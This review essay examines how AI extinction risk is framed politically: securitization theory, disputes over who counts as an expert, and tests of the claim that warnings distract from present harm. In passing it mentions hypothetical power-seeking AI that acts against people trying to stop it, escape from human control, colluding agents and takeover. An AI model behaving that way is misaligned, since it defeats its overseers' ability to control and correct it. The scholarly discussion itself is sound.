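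Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction, sounds urgent and compares AI with nuclear war. This classification seems too strong. The signatories wrote of "mitigating the risk", which belongs to the grammar of risk, and named neither an enemy nor an exceptional measure. The classification fits Yudkowsky's article much better. Although three longer statements by an international group of scientists also mention existential danger, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place them under risk because the scientists proposed research and international governance.

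They conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and gradually bring it into normal policymaking. They argue that threat talk can divert money to military aims, excuse bypassing ordinary procedures and make international agreement harder. In 2024, for instance, an advisory commission to Congress recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Such a plan could set off the security dilemma described in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), in which one state arms itself for protection, others can't tell whether it plans to attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe.

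But they also think national security can help. If Washington makes developers stop their models from assisting with biological weapons, that protects other countries too. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, against Chinese spies also protects other countries, because it keeps terrorists from stealing the weights.

The study shows how officials and experts talk, but not whether their audiences agreed or what effects the talk had, so its conclusions about consequences rest on other research and on argument. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study and has an interest in governments taking such risks seriously. However, they could have reached a more alarming conclusion than the one they did, which was to prefer ordinary regulation over emergency powers.

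### Who would speak for humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought governments too rarely treat threats to humanity as security matters. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a policy framework in which states and global institutions would protect humankind as a whole, partly through mutual restraint. National security is a poor substitute, because becoming stronger than its neighbours doesn't let a country defend its citizens from a danger that would kill everybody.

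In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise it, great powers can agree to protect humanity when the story of a common danger prevails, but rivalry usually leads each to protect its own power. In 1946, for example, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, the plan failed, and both countries built thousands of nuclear weapons.

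*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the routine of nuclear deterrence gives governments a sense of stability that they are reluctant to lose. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses nuclear weapons as a cautionary example of states adopting a technology that could destroy them and then being unable to get rid of it. Companies and armies that come to depend on AI might find it just as hard to give up.

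Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about what would happen if Sears got what he wants. They argue that his framework is itself a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which measures will save it, and the most powerful states would probably make those decisions. A "global security elite" could then pursue its own interests in everyone's name. They point out that empires have often justified violence as a defence of humanity or civilisation.

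They also object to treating risks as threats. An army at the border is a definite threat, and the emergency ends when it leaves. A risk can exist wherever someone might one day do harm, so a government that responds to it with emergency powers may never give them up. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation unless governments could watch everyone. Hobson worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so the criticism doesn't come only from people who dismiss the subject.

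Sears and his critics could both be right, since he explains why states rarely act for humanity and they describe what might go wrong if states did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers support for both views. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts once feared, but the treaty lets five states keep theirs while the other members promise never to build any. An AI treaty could easily repeat this inequality, for example by letting American and Chinese inspectors into other countries' data centres while exempting American and Chinese ones. An analyst could test Hobson and Corry's worry by asking who would hold the new powers under any proposal, who could take them away, and whether the rules would bind the states that wrote them. The record so far supports Sears more, because no government has yet received exceptional powers to prevent extinction by AI.

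### Securitized doesn't mean exaggerated

Analysts who use this theory set aside whether the threat is real. Wæver (2011), quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, calls being a security matter a quality "not of threats but of their handling". People can securitize a real danger, as the British government did when it took sweeping emergency powers against Nazi Germany. They can also securitize an unreal one, as the American and British governments did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they warned of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. In both cases a government named a threat to survival and enough people accepted exceptional measures. Because the theory describes both cases the same way, analysts have to examine the German army and the Iraqi arsenal to learn which threat was real.

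Some of the theory's terms are easy to misread. Buzan and colleagues write in the 1998 book that issues have to be "staged as existential threats" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). By "staged" they mean that a speaker must present the issue in a certain way, as a doctor does when she tells a patient to go to hospital immediately, not that the threat is faked. A critic who writes that companies have securitized AI is therefore not saying that they exaggerate. On the evidence above, the critic would also be wrong to treat the securitization as complete.

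Setting aside whether a warning is true makes cases easier to compare, but it leaves out what citizens most need to know before they grant a government emergency powers. The political theorist Rita Floyd tried to fill this gap in *The Morality of Security* (2019). In her account, a securitization can be just only if the threat is objectively real and the response is proportionate and has a reasonable chance of working.

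### When normal politics is too slow

The Copenhagen School usually prefers desecuritization, which means returning an issue to normal politics. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics". He argued that those in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and he had seen how governments use the right to any means that this gives them. Calling an issue a security threat also gives the state the main role and encourages people to look for an enemy, so he doubted that environmentalists should describe pollution that way. Polluters rarely intend the damage, while security policy grew out of conflicts in which each side deliberately opposed the other.

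That last objection is weaker for AI. In Joseph Carlsmith's argument, a power-seeking system has aims and acts against people who try to stop it, so it resembles an opponent far more than a polluted river does. But the system would start out in a company's data centre, and a government looking for an enemy may find it easier to blame a foreign rival than a machine built at home.

The preference for desecuritization is a default, and Buzan and colleagues allow that securitization can be the better choice in a particular situation. The ozone treaty shows how much normal politics can achieve, but governments had time to negotiate it and tighten it later because the damage built up over decades. Desecuritization would be harmful if a danger was real, spread faster than legislators could act and could not be reversed, and if an exceptional measure would have stopped it. Someone who thinks AI could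 escape human control within days has good reason to want officials who can shut down a data centre without waiting for a vote, while someone who expects many years of visible warning signs has less.

Legislators can reduce this drawback by settling emergency powers before anyone needs them. They can decide who may order a company to switch off a model, on what evidence and for how long, and which court can overrule the order. The powers would still be exceptional, but legislators would have debated them openly while still free to reject them.

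## Mapping who is treated as an expert

A legislator who wants advice about AI has to decide whom to ask. Researchers who hope to be asked often argue that their own training qualifies them to advise and somebody else's doesn't. Sociologists call this boundary-work, which means trying to draw the line between real and spurious expertise in one's own favour.

The term "boundary-work" comes from the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else, but had not agreed on one. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) pointed out that schools still teach chemistry and leave out alchemy. He therefore asked how scientists draw the line in public, and what they gain by drawing it there.

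### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the Academy

John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money and more teaching posts for Victorian scientists. The clergy were an obstacle because they controlled much of education, and governments still asked the Church for national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. Engineers were also an obstacle because they had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, so many people saw no reason to pay for research. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and a noble pursuit that needed no practical use when he compared it with engineering.

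Gieryn's second case is phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the phrenologist George Combe told his audiences to check his claims for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton replied that the public couldn't judge such matters, and challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Anatomists stood to lose authority because phrenologists claimed to have the only complete science of man. The anatomists won the dispute. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section.

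In Gieryn's third case, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using published research to build weapons, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that basic research at universities contributed very little to Soviet strength, so the government should not restrict it. But the panel also argued that American technology depended on this research, and hinted that the research deserved more money.

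Tyndall's aim was to expand the authority of scientists, the anatomists' was to expel rivals, and the panel's was to protect the autonomy of researchers. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Gieryn thought that interests influenced which of these true descriptions a speaker chose. He didn't accuse any of these speakers of bad faith.

### How to code a passage

To apply this to AI, an analyst would do the following:

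1. Collect passages in which members of each group say who is or isn't qualified to judge the danger.
2. Write down what the line depends on, such as a degree, a method or experience of harm, and who ends up outside it.
3. Code the purpose as expansion, expulsion or autonomy. Use "none" for a passage that answers an argument without judging the person who made it.
4. List what the group gains or loses if listeners accept the line.
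5. Check whether the group draws the line elsewhere for a different audience, as Tyndall did. This is the best evidence that advantage affects the choice.

A second person should code the passages independently, because it is easy to find the purpose one expects.

Some passages come from people who take the danger seriously. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubt about the danger with other kinds of scientific scepticism, lists "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords, and suggests ways to reduce such doubt among AI researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions people who dismiss ethics research as "non-technical". From the other side of the debate, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that much of the AI research from corporate laboratories and industry-funded academics is "junk science". The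 table shows how these and three more examples are coded.

| Passage | Who falls outside the line | Likely purpose | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Connelly: *Nature*'s editors lack the expertise to settle whether the danger is real | Journal editors | Expulsion | More standing for institutes that study the danger |
| Yampolskiy: "AI Risk Denialism" | Researchers who doubt the danger | Expulsion | Less need to treat doubters as equals |
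| Ethics research is "non-technical" | Ethics researchers | Expulsion | Jobs and grants for engineers |
| Hanna and Bender: "junk science" | Corporate laboratories and academics they fund | Expulsion | Policymakers consult independent critics |
| The DAIR reply: people whom AI affects most should have a say | Technologists who decide alone | Expansion, on behalf of others | Demand for research with those people |
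| Safety research is "science fiction" | Safety researchers | Expulsion, or none | Attention and money for work on present harm |

Several of these codes are debatable. Price and Connelly granted that leading scientists disagree, so they weren't presenting their own institute as the final authority. Someone who calls a scenario "science fiction" may only mean that it won't happen. This becomes boundary-work only if the speaker also denies that people who study the scenario are doing science. The "non-technical" example is second-hand, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't say who said it.

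An exchange from 2016 shows how an appeal to expertise can replace an argument. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and most who replied said in more than 25 years or never, but he hadn't asked whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that made Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influential. Their objection codes as "none", though the "We" in their title also draws attention to who is worried.

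The table has no example about autonomy, but the dispute over SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, provides one. Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, objected that the bill regulated the technology rather than its applications. This distinction makes whoever uses a model responsible and leaves developers free, much as the 1982 panel separated university research from Soviet weapons. Ng would gain from this, but he may also be right about many uses of AI. Nobody blames the maker of an electric motor for everything people do with it, though the comparison works less well for a system that can act without a user's instructions.

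### Two maps of the research

Researchers have also mapped the AI safety and AI ethics communities by their publications. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, and used 216 keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 that concern either field. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers, and linked those who had written together. In this network, 83 percent of links stayed within one community, compared with about 51 percent if these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to the divide. The study's percentages imply that for every 100 links between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

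Some of this difference comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label researchers by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote two papers together and nothing else will always get the same label, even if neither has ever thought about the divide. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels or rewired links, but this doesn't correct for these shared papers.

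They also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few bridging authors. The best-connected 5 percent of researchers lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4 percent after they shuffled the community labels. Most of this dependence has little to do with the divide, since a few prolific people connect everybody. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each community could reach each other in five links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

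Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. They collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025, 1,770 of them from the two main AI ethics conferences. Because AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took the other 1,780 from an earlier review and from the publications of safety organisations and individual researchers. They compared the papers' vocabulary by computer. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks.

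Some risks appeared almost entirely in one set of papers. Ethics researchers wrote about personal data taken without consent and people who can't appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote about agents that collude and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals. Both groups wrote about explaining what models do, malicious use, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and poorly documented training data. The safety papers had become more similar to the ethics papers over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that chatbots may be making all scientific writing more alike.

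Their selection probably exaggerates some differences, because they compared conference papers with the output of laboratories. They also didn't read the full papers, and a different annotator might have assigned different risks.

They distinguish four ways in which the communities deal with their tensions:

- In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side.
- In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, for instance by insisting that they only do technical work.
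- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences but work on separate agendas.
- In critical bridging, they set out where they disagree and look for problems to work on together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, especially for problems that both communities already study. They do not measure how common each one is.

A gap in a co-authorship network doesn't by itself show boundary-work. Cardiologists and dentists seldom write papers together, but neither group denies the other's expertise. Safety and ethics researchers may likewise seldom write together because they have different training, employers and problems. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't establish this. An analyst would need statements about who is qualified, such as a reviewer's report that rejects an ethics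 paper as not technical enough.

### A community with its own forums and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people become AI safety researchers. They describe the field as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, follow the community's career advice into a technology company, and later enter one of the community's competitions. At each stage, other members influence which questions and arguments the student takes seriously, without having to call outsiders unqualified.

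This account plausibly explains how a community could come to agree too easily, but some of its members have offered to pay for disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI. The fund would have helped decide which arguments won, and it collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company before the competition ended. Still, the offer is hard to explain if the fund only wanted to hear its own views.

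Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth. That is reasonable for one paper, but they therefore can't show that the safety community is unusual. Ethics researchers also have conferences, sponsors and online networks that influence newcomers. A symmetrical study would examine both communities in the same way.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of these may be peer review. Outsiders can more easily say that safety research isn't science when it appears mainly on forums and company websites.

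*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes AI safety as a space between fields, where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people and resources. The first of its three studies examines experiments that make speculative dangers tangible, such as stress tests of models. The second maps how researchers with mixed credentials connect academic and commercial institutions, and the third examines how job advertisements describe a role that nobody has clearly defined. The paper treats AI safety's ambiguities as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception.

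Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) make a similar argument about AI research as a whole. They argue that AI researchers can move between disciplines and sectors because nobody has fixed what counts as AI, and they call this vagueness strategic. The 1982 panel also benefited from leaving the boundary of basic science unclear. But such vagueness can cause trouble for people who rely on researchers. For example, a ministry that needs somebody to test a model for hacking ability may hire an "AI safety expert" who turns out to be a philosopher.

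### Famous people outside their field

Between 2014 and 2018, several of the best-known warnings came from people who were famous for work outside AI, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls them "expanding experts", because they extended the authority they had earned in one field to another. He traced their press statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He concluded that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that policymakers include them.

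People treated as experts can influence governments without knowing much about AI, so it is useful to trace who they are. Some AI specialists were involved, however. Stephen Hawking published his best-known warning, a May 2014 newspaper article, with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert on this question. In the talk *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) called the data in Bostrom's book suspicious in terms of expertise. Bostrom had used surveys of AI researchers and other interested groups to estimate when machines would match human ability. Choosing better respondents might improve those estimates, but it wouldn't settle what such machines would do.

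Galanos's recommendation also separates experts from non-experts, and the people it favours have changed. In 2018 it would mostly have helped those who thought the danger remote, but now it also helps those who warn of it, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anyone who wanted AI specialists included in the discussion in 2018 but objects to including them now should explain what has changed besides the specialists' opinions.

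### Whether the line is in the right place

The Edinburgh anatomists had selfish reasons to keep Combe out, but they were right to reject his claims about skulls. In 2018 researchers at Oxford compared head shape in thousands of brain scans with information about people's lives and abilities, and found no support for phrenology. But the phrenologists' idea that different parts of the brain do different things turned out to be partly correct, and scientists adopted it without accepting Combe as one of them. The anatomists' careers could explain why they excluded him, but somebody had to study brains to learn which of his claims deserved exclusion.

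Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), found no stable criteria that absolutely distinguish science from non-science, according to its publisher's summary. But not every line between them is arbitrary. Driving examiners have no definition of good driving that covers every situation, but they can fail someone who ignores a red light.

For AI, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map of topics helps to check two of the labels in the table. The safety papers most often discuss badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and models that fit their training data too closely, so "science fiction" is a poor description of them. "Non-technical" is also wrong as a general description of the ethics papers, which include work on fairness metrics and mathematical accounts of what happens inside models. However, the argument that AI could cause extinction is more speculative than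 most of these safety papers, and sound research on reliability doesn't make it correct.

People can also argue directly about where a line should run, as Kamala Harris, then vice president, did at the British summit in 2023. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) uses this as an example of people contesting what safety means and whom it is for. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, something that different communities can work on together without agreeing on a definition. Harris was expanding the subject to include present harm. Stretching the word "existential" blurs a useful distinction between a terrible crime against one person and the death of everyone, but a summit on AI safety could reasonably discuss both.

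In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue more carefully for a broad definition of safety research that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that this definition would let people judge such projects on their merits without first sorting them into camps. Readers can assess this argument without knowing what either philosopher would gain from it.

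Somebody who says "this debate belongs to social scientists" is doing boundary-work too. If people accept the claim, social scientists will get more grants and more seats on advisory committees, and engineers will get fewer. As with the anatomists, standing to gain from the claim doesn't make it wrong. Part of the argument that AI could cause extinction is about organisations, including whether companies would release a system they had reason to think dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar question when she explained how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals as normal before the Challenger disaster of 1986. Sociologists therefore have a good claim to be heard on how companies treat warning signs, but they have no special knowledge of whether a trained model will seek power.

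## Testing the charge that warnings distract from present harm

The complaint that fear of future AI distracts people from the harm AI does now is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made it in *Nature* in 2016, seven years before Calo's op-ed on the extinction statement. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about superintelligence. The scholar thought these stories made the subject easy to talk about, but that it wasn't necessarily where the greatest risk lay.

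These critics were describing the distraction as a side effect. Since 2023 some have added that AI companies cause it on purpose, and have compared the companies with the tobacco industry. Historians know a great deal about how that industry misled people, so the comparison can be checked point by point.

### How the cigarette companies kept a question open

The historian Robert Proctor coined the word agnotology for the study of how people produce ignorance and doubt, sometimes on purpose. Proctor and Schiebinger (2008), in *Agnotology*, collected early work in the field. In his opening chapter, Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance:

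- Native ignorance: nobody has found out yet. An example is how life began.
- Selective ignorance: people study one thing and so neglect another. European colonisers brought home quinine, but not the plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies. Perhaps nobody ever decided to leave that knowledge behind.
- Strategic ignorance: somebody works to keep others from knowing.

Proctor's main example of strategic ignorance is the American tobacco industry, which proceeded roughly as follows:

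1. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations expert John W. Hill convinced the companies that it would be better to fund science than to shun it.
2. In 1954 they set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry created a scientific controversy by giving academics such conflicts of interest.
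3. They demanded proof that nobody could supply. They dismissed studies of smokers as mere statistics. When mice painted with tobacco tar developed cancer, they conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens".
4. They paid for research on other subjects.
5. They used the open question to hold off regulators and to defend themselves in court. Their lawyers argued both that everybody had always known smoking was dangerous and that nobody had proved it.

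The fourth step matters most for the distraction charge. The Council spent most of its money on fields such as virology, genetics and immunology, which posed no threat to cigarette sales. It also funded studies of radon, carpet fumes and hazards at work. These subjects were respectable, but together they gave the impression that something other than tobacco was causing the harm. Galison and Proctor, in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, put the Council's spending at $450 million between 1954 and the 1990s, for more than 7,000 papers. Much of the research was excellent, and at least ten of the scientists later won Nobel Prizes. The Council generally let them publish whatever they found, since it had mostly chosen questions whose answers wouldn't hurt the industry.

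Proctor calls this "distraction science". Because no single paper reveals it, an analyst has to look at everything a funder paid for and ask what is missing. The pattern of funding alone can't rule out that the funder was simply interested in viruses, but the industry's internal documents, which became public through leaks and lawsuits, do. Some of them call the Council a "front" and a "shield", and a 1969 memo from the company Brown & Williamson states, "Doubt is our product." *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document which shows that companies promoted voluntary agreements on marketing, which they knew didn't work, to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments.

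In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method in other disputes. A main figure in the book is the physicist Frederick Seitz, who helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and later became a prominent doubter of global warming. They attribute the actions of Seitz and his allies more to a hostility to government regulation dating from the Cold War than to industry money. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, others later adopted the tobacco industry's tactics, which include distracting people from a product's ill effects.

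### Two opposite lessons for AI

Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies want what the tobacco companies wanted but use a new method. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives talk about a much greater harm that might come later. He argues that this talk makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and suggests that only the people who build such dangerous machines can control them. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

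Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that threatened AI companies' profits, and policy documents still dealt with proven risks. When Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament that September, she then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also claims that Elon Musk had used distraction before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail a high-speed railway in California.

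Several of these points are weaker than they look. At least one American government report from 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did mention that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, though it advised that this should have little effect on current policy. In the same speech, von der Leyen also urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and it became law in 2024. The Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, when European politicians were worried about competitiveness. California started building its railway in 2015 despite the hyperloop. Kayser-Bril himself thinks AI executives probably saw the power of the extinction story and used it, rather than agreeing on their strategy in a secret meeting.

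In 2018, Seth Baum warned instead that companies could manufacture doubt about superintelligence if regulation threatened their profits, as tobacco companies had about cancer. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so he has a stake in people taking such risks seriously. He called scepticism politicised when the speaker wants something other than a better understanding of the subject. Most scepticism about superintelligence seemed honest to him, and he accepted that it might be correct. He found only hints of the politicised kind, among AI researchers protecting their field's reputation and executives with reason to avoid regulation.

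Baum thought such a campaign could work even better than the tobacco industry's, for four reasons. First, the people who know most about AI also build it, so the public would have to rely on experts with a stake in the industry. Second, many computer scientists are sincerely sceptical, so a company could quote them without paying them. Third, nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. Fourth, some AI companies control the platforms where people get their information. He also anticipated Kayser-Bril's argument, noting that a company might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

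The most obvious difference between tobacco companies and AI companies that issue warnings is that the tobacco companies played down the danger. The table compares the two arguments with the tobacco case on this and other points.

| | Tobacco companies | Companies advertise future danger (Kayser-Bril) | Companies manufacture doubt about superintelligence (Baum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the product's worst danger | Played it down | No match: they play it up | Match: they would play it down |
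| Evidence of harm | Strong by the 1950s | Match for present harm, which researchers have documented | No match: experts disagree about the danger |
| Research money | Hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for harmless subjects | Partial match: companies fund much AI research, but nobody has shown that they choose subjects to hide harm | No public evidence of such a programme |
| Voluntary promises | Made to prevent binding rules | Partial match: companies make such promises, but may expect them to work | The same |
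| Proof of intent | Internal documents | None public | None public |

Kayser-Bril's own article contains a better match for the first row. He notes that when Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive products, their experts argued in court that the evidence was too weak. Tobacco companies used the same defence, and Meta and YouTube were using it against a charge of present harm.

The work that Alex Hanna and Emily Bender dismiss as junk science in Scientific American includes a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. Company-funded research of this kind may exaggerate what a product can do, whereas most of the research that the tobacco industry funded had nothing to do with tobacco.

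Agnotology works best in hindsight. Proctor can call the Council's research a distraction because doctors know that smoking causes most lung cancer, and because he has read the industry's files. Analysts of AI have neither advantage, since experts still disagree about the risk of extinction and most of the companies' files are closed. Sam Altman's 2015 email to Musk, which did become public, suggests that Altman was worried about AI rather than planning a diversion.

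Even so, warnings could distract people without anyone intending it. A legislator who spends her week on superintelligence may neglect faulty welfare software for the same reason the colonisers neglected those plants.

### The distraction charge, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the charge from editorials, interviews and blog posts. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the charge being wrong. Their version has two premises:

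1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. Hype and investment increase.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm AI causes today.

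The charge is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. For each alleged effect of such talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harm.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than worry about extinction does, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

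Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while minimising the dangers of their products, so wealth and power explain executives' influence better than warnings do.

When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. That year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to think about danger would be unlikely to do that. Frightening people is also a risky way to avoid regulation.

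**Legislation.** In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several Californian bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one subject doesn't always reduce attention to another. They grant that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harm but might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

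Their point about ChatGPT is strong, because its release came just before both the investment boom and the best-known warnings. The Google example is weak, since a company has to respond to a scandal even if it would rather talk about something else. They also make the charge easier to refute than it needs to be by requiring all four effects to occur. The charge would hold if warnings drew attention away from present harm by any one route, even one they don't list, such as research grants.

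They conclude that attention to present harm has not fallen, and in some cases has grown. That doesn't quite answer the charge either, because testing it requires an estimate of how much attention present harm would have received without the warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper ran 40 articles on biased algorithms in 2022 and 60 in 2023. If it would have run 80 in 2023 without the extinction warnings, the warnings displaced 20 articles even though coverage grew.

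### What frightening headlines did to 10,800 people

An experiment can provide that estimate by comparing people who read the warnings with people who don't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

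The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

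Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

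| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
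| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they also distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in the second experiment, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been due to chance. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether the headlines affect people in Britain differently.

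Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who seriously imagined the end of humanity would presumably rate its impact much higher than that of a biased hiring program, so some participants may not have pictured extinction vividly.

These experiments are the best evidence so far on how warnings affect individual concern, and they count against the simplest version of the distraction charge. But participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines, not months of news, and by 2024 many in the control group had probably heard the warnings already. The experiments also can't rule out very small effects.

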